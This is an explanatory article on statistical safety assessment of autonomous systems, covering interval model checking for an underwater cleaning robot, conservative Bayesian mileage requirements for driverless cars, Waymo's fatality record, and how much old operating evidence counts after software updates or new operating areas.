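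The model had eight unknown probabilities. Before the mission, a model checker derived a formula for each requirement in terms of these unknowns, so the robot only had to insert new estimates as it worked. This saves computing power, though the formulas can be hard to derive for complex models.

After 49 simulated missions, the estimated probability of completing the next one was between 0.857 and 0.961, and the estimated probability of a catastrophic failure was between 0.0008 and 0.00155. Both ends of the catastrophic-failure interval use the same conservative estimate for a catastrophic step, which was about three times too high, so the true risk probably lies below the whole interval. The later framework addresses this with a two-sided estimator for rare events.

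The paper's abstract mentions data from a real-world deployment, but the experiments are simulations that use values from PANDORA, a European project on underwater robots.

### From simulation to the sea

The detailed results for the six-chain mission come from a single simulated run. Gerasimou, in *Robust Bayesian Verification*, has published the code and the simulator, so others can change the rates and run it again. (Anyone who reimplements the method should note that the article's main text cites the equations for the two estimators the wrong way round. The caption to its mission diagram has them right.)

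Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that building the model takes expertise in both the robot and its surroundings, and that the amount of computation grows with the number of unknown rates. They also treat the rates of inspection, travel and preparation as known from earlier trials. If a strong current slows the robot, the assumed travel rate will be wrong, and the energy interval won't reflect that error, however carefully they estimated the cleaning rates.

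The model also assumes that the robot always knows which state it is in. In the valve study's example, a robot whose sensors miss the muddy water continues at normal speed and never finds the valves. Zhao and colleagues expect that several estimates would then conflict with their priors at once, which could serve as an alarm, but they left detailed examples for later work.

Other robots have used model checking outside a simulator. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite a 2022 trial in which an underwater vehicle collected data from a network of sensors, using policies from a planner that includes probabilistic model checking. These policies outperformed existing hand-designed ones. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also describe a project in which mobile robots in offices and care homes repeatedly used model checking to plan their tasks. These trials support using model checking for planning, but they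 did not test the interval estimators for failure and damage.

More recent work on the estimators and interval models remains largely computational. In 2026, Gerasimou and Zhao used models of the fruit-picking robot and a currency-trading service to test their method for deriving priors. In a controlled experiment with one unknown probability, the method's average estimates were within 0.004 of the assumed true values. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) uses data to build interval models of systems that rely on cameras.

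*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends model checking with intervals to more complex requirements, such as carrying out tasks in a certain order. It shows that the problem becomes harder when an interval runs from zero to a positive number, because the move may then be impossible. A damage rate estimated from a single prior probability statement always has such an interval.

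## Driverless cars on public roads: how many miles support a fatality bound

The underwater robot has cleaned chains only in simulation, but driverless cars have a long public record. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculates how far the cars must drive to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. Much later work starts from this calculation, which uses classical statistics and no prior.

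In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car has a probability p of a fatality in each mile, it completes n miles without one with probability (1 − p)^n. At the human rate, this probability falls to 5% when

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by then.

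Those 275 million miles are a minimum, because they assume that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculate the miles needed to show that a car is better than human drivers if its true fatality rate is 20% lower. The car needs about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of passing the test, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. The human rate also changes over time, and had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot show that a car is safe by test-driving alone.

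### The partial prior and its worst case

Zhao and colleagues address the same question with conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which lets an assessor count evidence from before the road test. The assessor first gives a probability θ that the unknown fatality rate per mile is at most ε, the engineering goal. In the main example, ε is 1.09 × 10^−10, one hundredth of the human rate. The assessor also sets a minimum possible rate, p_low, here 10^−15, because a tyre can burst or an engine fail however well the software drives.

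The claim under test is that the rate is at most p, and the assessor wants a posterior probability c that this is true. For a record with no deaths, we can find the worst prior by moving probability around:

- Any probability between ε and p supports the claim, so the worst prior has none there and puts the whole of 1 − θ above p.
- Among the rates above p, the one most likely to survive the test is the lowest, so the 1 − θ goes just above p.
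- Among the rates up to ε, the one least likely to survive is the highest, so θ goes to ε itself.

The worst prior therefore describes a car that either just meets its goal or just misses the claim. Under it, each mile without a death multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by (1 − ε)/(1 − p), which is very close to e^(p − ε). The odds start at θ/(1 − θ) and have to reach c/(1 − c), so

θ/(1 − θ) · e^(n(p − ε)) = c/(1 − c)

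and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

For 95% confidence in the human rate, the required mileages are:

| Method | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| Kalra and Paddock | 275 million |
| Bayes with a uniform prior | 275 million |
| Bayes with the Jeffreys prior | 176 million |
| CBI, θ = 0.9 | 69 million |
| CBI, θ = 0.5 | 273 million |
| CBI, θ = 0.1 | 476 million |

The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for assessors who want to assume little. It requires about 100 million fewer miles than the uniform prior, only because it puts more probability near zero.

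### Why a conservative method can require fewer miles

With θ = 0.9, the worst-case method requires only a quarter of RAND's mileage. The odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, so the test has to roughly double them. With θ = 0.1, the odds start at 1 to 9, so the test has to multiply them by 171. The two methods require about the same mileage when θ is just under one half.

Most of the final confidence comes from the prior. An assessor who is 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver is already at least 90% sure that it is as safe as one. The 69 million miles add five percentage points, and if θ were 0.95, the formula would require no driving at all. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern with their gamma prior. CBI uses θ as given, so the main difficulty becomes justifying θ rather than accumulating miles.

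The saving also disappears as the claimed bound gets tighter. With θ = 0.9, CBI requires more miles than the classical method for any bound less than a third above the goal. No mileage supports a bound below the goal, for the same reason that the robot's damage estimate could not fall below ε.

"Confidence" also has two meanings in these rows. RAND's 95% is a classical confidence level, while the 95% in the Bayesian rows is the probability, given the prior, that the car meets the claim.

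### When people have died

Earlier versions of CBI dealt only with failure-free tests, because developers of nuclear protection systems treat any failure as serious. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to records with k deaths. The likelihood of such a record peaks at the observed rate k/n. The worst prior still has two points. It puts 1 − θ at the rate above p that fits the record best, and θ at the rate between p_low and ε that fits it worst. As long as the observed rate is no higher than p, the required mileage is about

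n ≈ (k · ln(p/x1) + ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)]) / (p − x1)

where x1 is either p_low or ε, whichever makes the record less likely.

They compare four methods on two invented records, again for 95% confidence:

| Method | 43 deaths, rate at most 0.872 per 100 million miles | 1 death, rate at most 0.412 per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| "Classical" | 4.97 billion miles | 0.243 billion miles |
| Uniform prior | 6.40 billion | 1.15 billion |
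| Jeffreys prior | 6.33 billion | 0.948 billion |
| CBI, θ = 0.9 | 78.9 billion | 3.88 billion |

The "classical" row is not directly comparable with the others. Its figures come from Kalra and Paddock's test of whether a car's fatality rate is below the human rate of 1.09, assuming the car's true rate is 0.872 or 0.412. The other rows give the miles needed to show that the rate is below 0.872 or 0.412, which is a stricter claim. An exact classical limit for that claim would require almost the same mileage as the uniform prior.

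The figure of 243 million miles in the last column is also wrong. It is lower than the 275 million miles that RAND requires when nobody has died. It comes from a normal approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend only when they expect more than 30 deaths, and here the expected number is one. After one death in 243 million miles, the exact 95% upper limit on the fatality rate is 1.95 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate.

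CBI's figures depend heavily on the minimum p_low, which had no effect when there were no deaths. The next table varies only p_low in the one-death example.

| Lowest possible rate per mile | Miles required by CBI, θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1.09 × 10^−10 (the goal itself) | 1.09 billion |
| 10^−12 | 2.20 billion |
| 10^−15 | 3.88 billion |
| 0 | no mileage is enough |

After a death, the worst prior puts its 90% on a nearly perfect car, one whose fatality rate is p_low. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death is overwhelming evidence that the car being assessed is not that good. The lower p_low is, the stronger this evidence becomes. If an assessor sets p_low to zero, perhaps thinking that this assumes less, a single death rules out the claim permanently, however many miles the car then drives without another. I expect most people to defend θ carefully and pick p_low almost casually,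 which would be a mistake.

The 43-death result looks too pessimistic to be useful. Forty-three deaths in 78.9 billion miles is one in 1.8 billion, sixteen times better than the claimed bound. Under the worst prior, we would expect either about 688 deaths or none, so 43 is extremely unlikely in both cases. This is another prior-data conflict, which the calculation does not detect. Zhao and colleagues defend the gap between CBI and the other methods as in the interest of public safety. But an assessor who could justify even a small probability for rates between ε and p would need far fewer miles, so a record like this is a reason to revisit the partial prior.

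### Recovering from one fatality

Suppose a car has driven n1 miles without a death, enough to support some bound p, and then someone dies. The investigators find no design fault. The company calls it bad luck, keeps its prior and asks to go on testing. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more miles without a death would restore the same bound at the same confidence. Their formula gives these values for θ = 0.9 and 95% confidence:

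| Miles before the death | Bound supported, per 100 million miles | Extra miles to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 1.09 | 1.49 billion |
| 840 million | 0.1 | 13.7 billion |
| 21 billion | 0.0145 | 66 billion |
| 98 billion | 0.0117 | 8.9 billion |
| no limit | approaches 0.0109 | approaches 9.2 billion |

In the first row, which is the important one for a real company, one death adds more than twenty times the miles of the original test. In the classical calculation, one death raises the requirement from 275 million to 435 million miles, an increase of only 160 million.

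The extra mileage needed after a death at first rises with n1, because a longer clean record supports a stronger bound, which is harder to restore. It falls as the bound gets close to the goal, because the total mileage required after one death then grows only slowly, and a car with a longer clean record has already driven more of it. After 60 billion clean miles, the total is about 103 billion, which leaves about 43 billion to drive. The extra mileage is lowest in this range when the total reaches about 106 billion. Beyond that point, a car that only just meets its goal would be expected to have had about twelve deaths, so a record with a single death is less likely for that car than for a nearly perfect one. The worst prior therefore has its 90% at ε instead of p_low, and the extra mileage rises slightly towards 1/ε, whatever the values of θ and c. No fleet will drive that far soon, so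 the last three rows are mainly of mathematical interest.

### A robot on a restricted site

These distances are large because the target is strict. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), the conference paper that preceded the car study, uses looser targets for a vehicle that makes regular inspection rounds on an offshore rig. The goal is one failure in 10,000 miles, and the claim is at most one in 1,000.

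With θ = 0.9, the formula gives 830 failure-free miles, compared with about 3,000 for the classical method. With θ = 0.1, it gives 5,700. A robot moving at two miles an hour could cover 830 miles in less than three weeks of continuous work, and five robots together could do it in a few days.

If the lowest possible rate is one in a million miles, one failure during the test still raises the required test distance from 830 miles to about 7,700, which is slow but possible to complete.

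Counting more frequent events also reduces the number of failure-free miles required for cars. Kalra and Paddock's requirement is 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Neither distance supports a claim about deaths, since a car could have fewer minor crashes and more deadly ones.

### Each claim has its own worst case

Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing the worst-case prior for claim A to assess claim B always errs towards optimism. For B, that prior is just one member of the set, and the worst member gives a result at least as bad.

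The two claims in the example are a confidence bound and the posterior mean. For the confidence bound, the worst prior keeps 10% of its probability just above p as long as there are no fatalities. For the posterior mean, it puts that 10% at a rate that falls as the miles accumulate, as it did for the underwater robot. The table shows the confidence that a car is at least as safe as a human driver, calculated with each prior for θ = 0.9.

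| Miles without a death | Correct worst case | With the prior that is worst for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 90.9% | 96.2% |
| 69 million | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| 96 million | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| 200 million | 98.7% | 100% |

After 10 million miles, the wrong prior gives more than 95% confidence, although the test has actually raised confidence by less than one percentage point. After 96 million miles, the moving point drops below the human rate. Both points of the prior then satisfy the claim, so the calculated confidence is 100%.

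Using the prior that is worst for the confidence bound to find the highest posterior mean is just as bad a mistake as the reverse. After 10 million miles, that prior gives a mean of 0.11 deaths per 100 million miles, while the highest is 0.40. An assessor who needs several kinds of result therefore has to solve a separate problem for each.

### Why fewer disengagements do not establish safety

Deaths are too rare to show a trend, so many people look at disengagements instead. A disengagement happens when the driver supervising a test car takes over from the software. Companies that test on public roads report disengagements, and the rate per mile has fallen over the years. Zhao and colleagues give two reasons not to base a safety decision on this decline.

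First, the number of disengagements depends on the human driver as well as the car. A nervous driver takes over when there is no danger, while an inattentive one may miss a danger that happens to cause no harm. Drivers also tend to pay less attention as the car improves. For example, a car might make 100 dangerous errors per million miles, of which its driver catches 99. After an update it might make only 20, but the driver now trusts it more and catches 18. Disengagements would fall by more than 80%, while uncaught errors would double, from one to two. A company that knows regulators are watching the number of disengagements can also lower it by telling its drivers to intervene less.

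Second, a trend describes the average effect of past updates, but the safety of today's car depends on the latest one. If that update introduced a fault, a model fitted to the earlier data will keep predicting improvement until the next failure. Any software has this problem, but Zhao and colleagues think it is worse for cars that rely so much on machine learning.

Software reliability growth models, which describe statistically how software's failure rate falls as it is repaired, can forecast disengagements well. In the 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues fitted these models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data and improved the forecasts by correcting for the models' past errors. They recommend the corrected forecasts for planning tests. They suggest that a forecast could also supply a prior for CBI if someone first removed the spurious events from the log and showed that the model's predictions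 at 99% confidence were right about 99% of the time. Researchers have rarely checked such models at that level of confidence.

Cars with nobody at the wheel have no driver to take over, so for the largest fleets the figure is losing its relevance anyway.

### The record in 2026 and what it counts

Waymo publishes the most detailed record. Its September 24, 2026 update (Waymo, 2026) covers 271.3 million "rider-only" miles through June 2026, according to the company's safety data page. These miles were driven without a human driver, so they exclude test miles with a safety driver. They come from Waymo's five taxi service areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

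Waymo compares crashes of several kinds with those of human drivers, but does not report fatal crashes separately. It says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. It includes fatal crashes in the category "serious injury or worse", where it reports 55 fewer crashes than the human benchmark, a 95% reduction. This implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones, so at most three of the crashes in this comparison can have been fatal, unless a fatal crash is missing from the data because Waymo could not obtain the police report.

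Other sources describe two deaths that fall within this mileage:

- On January 19, 2025, a car drove at high speed into the back of a Waymo that had stopped at a red light in San Francisco. SegmentFault reports a six-car pile-up that killed one person and injured five. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, calls it the first fatal crash involving a truly driverless vehicle. (An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, but with a safety driver on board.)
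- On September 14, 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. According to Boing Boing (2025), another vehicle then hit the motorcyclist and drove away. A copy of the federal crash report, in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, gives the Waymo's speed as 8 miles per hour.

A third death happened after the period the mileage figure covers and outside the five areas. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

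Two deaths is therefore a minimum for the period, and it includes any death in a crash that involved a driverless Waymo, whoever caused it. In both cases another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and the same had happened in 48 of them.

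The definition can also leave out crashes to which the car contributed. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. In October 2025, one of its cars stopped in a freeway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge because it was not qualified to drive there. An SUV tried to get around it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. If they had died, the comparison would not have included their deaths, because nothing touched the Waymo.

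Other fleets add little usable evidence. The Chinese operator Apollo Go announced more than 118 million driverless miles in February 2026, but Understanding AI points out that the Chinese government releases no crash data. Without a value for k, this n can't be used to bound the fatality rate.

### What 271 million miles can support

The answer depends on which deaths count. Take first a claim about deaths that the car causes, and assume that an investigation would attribute neither crash to the Waymo. Then k is 0, and the formulas give:

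| Method | Confidence in a rate of at most 1.09 per 100 million miles | Bound supported with 95% confidence, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 94.8% | 1.10 |
| CBI, θ = 0.9 | 99.4% | 0.29 |
| CBI, θ = 0.5 | 94.9% | 1.10 |
| CBI, θ = 0.1 | 67% | 1.9 |

By this count, the fleet was about 4 million miles short of RAND's 275 million miles at the end of June. Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week in March 2026, so it must have reached 275 million within days. Kalra and Paddock had called such distances impossible for the fleets of 2016.

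This does not quite show that the cars are safer than people. The figure of 1.09 includes all deaths, whoever caused them, so a fair comparison would need a human rate for at-fault deaths only, which would be lower. The result for θ = 0.9 also depends on a belief in a hundredfold improvement that someone would have to justify.

When both deaths are counted, the observed rate is 0.74 deaths per 100 million miles. That is below the human rate of 1.09, but the exact 95% upper limit is 2.3. With a uniform prior, the confidence that the true rate is at most 1.09 is only 57%.

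CBI with θ = 0.9 gives practically zero confidence that the car meets the same goal as before, and less than 2% however high the assessor sets p_low. The low value is partly the assessor's fault, because the assessor chose a prior for deaths caused by the car and applied it to a record of deaths near the car. The goal allows about one death in 9 billion miles. No car can be that safe if the count includes people who drive into the back of it, so the goal has to be more modest when the count includes other people's mistakes.

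To take illustrative numbers, one could instead start out 90% sure that the rate is at most half the human one, and certain that it is at least 0.1 per 100 million miles, because other drivers will always cause some deaths. The two deaths then reduce the worst-case confidence that the rate is no higher than the human one from 90% to 53%. If nobody else died, that confidence would reach 95% after 558 million miles in total, which would take about another 72 weeks at 4 million miles a week. The Dallas crash suggests that going that long without another death is unlikely.

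The human benchmark is a poor match for a driverless fleet, and can make the fleet look either worse or better than it is. RAND's figure divides deaths by the miles of all vehicles. A death in a six-car pile-up therefore counts once against the miles of six cars, whereas an operator that counts every crash involving its cars would count that death in full against its own miles. This makes the fleet look worse. On the other hand, the national figure includes roads of every type and motorcycles, whose riders die about twenty times as often per mile. Waymo advises against using a national average. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and none of its present cities gets much snow.

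The record is far stronger for serious injuries. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles give an exact 95% upper limit of 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of Waymo's local human benchmark of 0.21, and a gap that wide needs no prior. For less severe crashes, an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The institute's president described this as a result "on a limited scale", and the institute wants better federal data on automated vehicles.

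All these calculations treat the 271.3 million miles as a test of a single, unchanged system. Waymo pools miles from many software and hardware releases, and more than half of those miles were driven after September 2025, when the total was 127 million. If an update changed the fatality rate, the miles driven before it reflect the old rate.

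## A software update or a new city: when earlier miles still count

If an update makes a car twice as dangerous, the average failure rate over all its miles is too high for the old version and too low for the new one. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* warns that every change of equipment, software or operating area can weaken what past data predict. A simple safety subsystem does not remove the problem. Zhao and colleagues point out that its success depends on which errors the driving software makes, and an update changes those errors.

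A new city has the same effect without any change to the car, because it brings a different mix of weather, traffic and roadworks.

The strictest response is to start counting miles again from zero. The standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also requires tests on the same software version, and says that reusing older data is probably infeasible for machine-learned components, because nobody can explain what changed inside them. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, suggest that this rule may be too harsh. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old record should still count for something, though it is difficult to say how much.

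### Two rates and a belief that links them

Zhao and colleagues give the old version, or the old city, one unknown fatality rate per mile and the new one another. The assessor states two beliefs:

- With probability θ, the old rate is at most the engineering goal ε.
- With probability φ, the new rate is no higher than the old one.

Both rates are also at least p_low. The old version has driven nA miles and the new version nB, both without a death. The assessor wants to be confident that the new version's rate is at most p.

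The worst prior that fits these beliefs has three points:

| Probability | Old rate | New rate |
|---|---|---|
| φ + θ − 1 | ε | ε |
| 1 − θ | just above p | just above p |
| 1 − φ | p_low | just above p |

The second row is the doubt about the old version. It lowers confidence most if both versions are only slightly worse than claimed, since they are then likely to pass their tests. The third row is the doubt about the change. It lowers confidence most if the old version was nearly perfect, because no amount of safe driving by the old version can then reduce that doubt. Confidence is also lower if the two doubts never coincide, which leaves a probability of only φ + θ − 1 for the first row. If φ is no greater than 1 − θ, the first row has no probability left and the worst-case confidence is zero.

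After the test, the weights of the three rows are

- G = (φ + θ − 1) · e^(−ε(nA + nB))
- D1 = (1 − θ) · e^(−p(nA + nB))
- D2 = (1 − φ) · e^(−p_low·nA − p·nB)

and the confidence in the claim is G / (G + D1 + D2). Old miles shrink D1 as fast as new miles do, but have almost no effect on D2.

### How many new miles the claim needs

The main example has the same settings as the single-version case: θ is 0.9, the goal is a hundredth of the human rate, and the claim is 95% confidence that the new version is at least as safe as a human driver. (Zhao and colleagues at one point describe this as a claim to be 100 times safer, but the bound they use is parity.) The formula gives these requirements, in millions of miles without a death:

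| Confidence φ that the new version is no worse | No old miles | 69 million old miles | 400 million | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 79 | 19 | 0 | 867 |
| 0.95 | 112 | 73 | 17 | 1,020 |
| 0.8 | 194 | 177 | 161 | 1,167 |

For the old version, 69 million miles are just enough to support the claim. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the claim applies to it too, without any testing. With a 1% doubt, the new version needs 19 million test miles, and with a 20% doubt it needs 177 million, which Zhao and colleagues give as around 170 million.

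By the table's figures, at φ = 0.99 the 69 million old miles reduce the new miles needed by 60 million, so each old mile replaces 0.87 of a new one. Each replaces 0.57 at φ = 0.95 and only 0.25 at φ = 0.8.

Even when an update is certain to have improved the system, using the old version's distribution as the prior for the new one can make the new version look safer than the evidence supports. Suppose the old failure probability per demand is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.01, and the update reduces 0.01 to 0.001 but leaves 0.0001 unchanged. After the new version handles 1,000 demands without a failure, the old distribution gives a mean failure probability of 0.0001, while the correct mean is 0.00036. The old distribution gives too low a mean because a system with a failure probability of 0.01 would almost certainly have failed during the test, whereas one with a failure probability of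 0.001 could easily pass.

### Why 80% confidence seems worse than none

At φ = 0.8, the new version needs 177 million miles, but a fresh assessment needs only 69 million. An assessor might reasonably ask why they shouldn't throw away the old record and start again.

Zhao and colleagues reply that discarding what one knows may be unwise, though comparing the results with and without it can be informative. They also note that the two assessments start from different beliefs. The fresh assessment assumes 90% confidence that the version under test meets the goal, while the two-rate model assumes this only for the old version and something weaker for the new one.

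The second reply is the convincing one. The stated beliefs guarantee only 70% confidence that the new version meets the goal. Starting from that confidence, a test that didn't use the old record would take 194 million miles, so the old record saves about 17 million miles of driving. A 69-million-mile test would be enough only for someone who could justify 90% confidence in the new version directly.

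### A record that is too good

The last column of the table looks wrong. With φ = 0.99, a new version needs no test miles if the old version drove 400 million miles, but 867 million if it drove 100 billion.

The reason is the third row of the prior. A car that just meets the goal would be expected to cause about eleven deaths in 100 billion miles, so a record with none suggests that the old version was better than the goal. In the worst prior, the only old version better than the goal is the nearly perfect one whose successor fails the claim, so evidence that the old version was better is also evidence that the new one fails. With no new miles, the worst-case confidence at φ = 0.99 rises from 89% to nearly 99% at about 630 million old miles, then falls to 95% at 14 billion and below 1% at 100 billion. Beyond that point, every 99 further old miles add one mile to the testing the new version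 needs.

This decline won't appear soon for cars when the failures counted are deaths. It starts much earlier when the goal is looser. For a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles, it starts after a few thousand miles.

Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to the belief that an extremely good old version must have an inadequate successor. They agree that experience would not normally support this belief, but nothing the assessor has stated rules it out. An absurd worst case like this may mean that the assessor has left out a belief the evidence would support, or has translated the evidence wrongly. It may also be the limit of a series of individually plausible priors, in which case the assessor has to accept it.

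### Where confidence in an improvement comes from

Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence for φ. A replacement built to the same specification by better methods will probably be safer, but a good process can still produce an unusually poor system. An update that removes known defects usually helps, although bug fixes sometimes introduce new bugs. In both cases the assessor can look up how often similar changes have made things worse.

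When the surroundings change, they use an argument from stress testing. Suppose a car has four failures per million miles in rain and one in dry weather. If 30% of its miles in the old city were in rain, its overall rate there was 1.9 per million. In a new city with 10% rain, it would be 1.3. We can predict that the overall rate will fall without knowing the two separate rates, as long as rain is more dangerous than dry weather, the new city has less of it, and each is as hard to drive in as before. The last assumption is the weakest, since wet roads may be harder to drive on in a hilly city than in a flat one.

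They also show that an assessor needs fewer new miles if they state 90% confidence that the new version, as well as the old, meets the goal. With φ = 0.95 and 69 million old miles, their formula reduces the requirement in the main example from 73 million new miles, which is no improvement on starting over, to 47 million, which is.

With φ = 0.8, or any φ between 0.1 and 0.9, the same formula gives 81 million. A fresh start needs only 69 million, so counting the old record increases the number of miles required. Before the test, the worst prior can put some probability on an old version that fails on every mile and a new version that meets the goal. That combination supports the claim, but the first safe mile by the old version rules it out. At φ = 0.95, one such mile lowers the worst-case confidence in the new version from 90% to 89.5%.

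The choice between these statements greatly affects the result, so an assessor could be tempted to pick whichever requires the least driving. Salako and colleagues call doing so "an unethical and dangerous practice".

### An improvement whatever the old rate was

*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) traces both oddities to φ being an average over all possible old rates, which doesn't show how the chance of improvement depends on the old rate. The new version could be almost certain to improve on a bad old version and almost certain to be worse than a very good one, and φ could still be 0.95.

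A replacement system is less likely to match the old one if the old one turns out to be exceptional, even if history shows that products of the new process beat products of the old process in 95% of random pairs. But if engineers fix a known weakness by adding an independent safety monitor, the combined system should fail only in situations where the old one also failed, so it is no worse however good the old one was. The remaining doubt is whether this analysis contains a mistake.

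The 2022 paper calls this second case unconditional improvement. Formally, the probability that the new rate is no higher than the old one must be φ within every interval of old rates, not just overall. Under this condition the confidence no longer falls as old miles accumulate. As nA grows without limit, the worst case approaches

φ·e^(−ε·nB) / (φ·e^(−ε·nB) + (1 − φ)·e^(−p·nB))

which is the single-version formula with φ in the place of θ. An assessor who has only 50% confidence in the goal, but 95% confidence in an unconditional improvement, would eventually reach 95% confidence in the new version before it had driven a mile.

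This result is much stronger than the earlier ones, but it also depends on a much stronger belief. The condition would be hard to defend for a driving network retrained from scratch, which looks more like a replacement than a repair. The theorem also describes only the limit, not how many old miles are enough to get close to it.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024) studies the condition at greater length in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment* and asks how heavily an assessor should discount old evidence. She notes that existing guidelines permit "proven in use" arguments but don't specify how much weight to give the earlier use.

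### Confidence that there are no faults at all

Some systems are simple enough that an assessor can assign a positive probability to the design having no faults. In *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) combine this probability with the operating record from before the change and with confidence that the change did not make the system less reliable.

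The belief is valuable for long-term predictions. A car whose fatality rate equals the human one has about a 34% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death, and almost no chance of driving a billion. A fault-free design never causes a failure, however far the car drives, so the probability of driving any distance without a failure is at least the probability that the design is fault-free. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini find that the old record can contribute substantially, especially while the new version has little experience of its own, but only up to a limit that depends partly on how strong the analysis of the change is.

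For a machine-learned driver, nobody could seriously claim a useful probability of having no faults, so this route is mainly for safety subsystems.

### The same car in winter and summer

More recent papers focus on changes in driving conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an unchanged car that has driven in a city in autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. They count scenarios instead of miles. In their example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, which they take as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. The 90% figure is a judgement, and they plan to replace it with a measured comparison of the two seasons.

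Their numerical results appear too optimistic. They start from 80% confidence, for each season, that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000, and report 89.9% confidence in a bound of one in 1,000 after 1,000 winter scenarios and 200 summer ones. Take instead a prior that gives

- 70% to a car that just meets the goal in both seasons,
- 10% to one that just misses the bound in both,
- 10% to one that is perfect in winter and just misses the bound in summer,
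- 10% to one that always fails in winter and just meets the goal in summer.

This satisfies every constraint in the paper and yields 84.7%, so the true worst case cannot be higher. The 200 summer scenarios alone would give 82.7%, so the winter record adds at most two percentage points here.

Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, goes further and treats the failure probability in each type of driving condition as a separate unknown, and the mix of conditions as uncertain too. This suits a move to a new city because the assessor can keep the evidence of how the car performs in rain or at night and change only how often those conditions occur. The drawback is a more detailed model with less data for each condition.

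### Twenty updates in a row

Each of these theorems covers a single change, but a commercial fleet goes through many. The 2022 paper calls its results a first step towards evidence that spans a series of changes, and the 2026 paper leaves software updates to future work.

If the assessor is 99% sure that each update did not make the car worse, the chance that at least one of 20 updates did could be as high as 20%. The guaranteed confidence that today's version is no worse than the original is then 80%, which is the last row of the mileage table. Over those 20 updates, the value of an original mile falls from nearly a full mile to a quarter of one.

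Waymo's record can illustrate the effect. Suppose its fleet had changed only once, in September 2025, after 127 million of its 271.3 million miles. Count only deaths that its cars caused, and assume there were none. With θ = 0.9, the confidence in parity with human drivers is 99.4% if the change certainly did no harm, 98.1% if φ is 0.95, and 93.6% if φ is 0.8. The real fleet kept changing after that date, so even these figures give the recent miles too much weight.

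### When nobody knows when the rate changed

A company knows when it updated its software, but when a robot's water jet is wearing out, the controller has to infer the change from the log. For this, Zhao and colleagues suggest interval change-point detection, which Zhao, Calinescu and others in the group introduced in 2020 for robots that check a model of their mission as they work.

Change-point detection compares how well a constant failure rate and a changed one explain the same log. The underwater robot failed 4 times in 400 hours of cleaning and then 10 times in the next 100. If the rate in each constant stretch has a gamma prior with a mean of 0.02 per hour and a strength of 50 hours, this record is about 400 times as probable with a change at hour 400 as with no change. Because the time of a change isn't known in advance, a detector has to consider every possible moment and weight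 each by how likely a change was to happen then.

That weighting needs a prior with some information about how long a rate usually stays constant. *Robust Bayesian inference in complex models with possibility theory* (2022), which represents weak knowledge by upper limits on probability, shows that without this information, the best explanation of any log is a new rate at every observation, which makes it impossible to detect a change. The same paper notes that a single freak observation looks just like the start of a change until later data arrive. Raising an alarm sooner therefore leads to more false alarms.

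After an alarm, the robot should discard the old hours, and it may have to discard the old priors too. The experts in the earlier example expected 0.01 to 0.03 failures per hour, with a strength of 100 to 1,000 hours, but they were describing a jet in good condition. Applying their priors to the last 100 hours alone gives an interval from 0.018 to 0.065, still well below the observed rate of 0.1.

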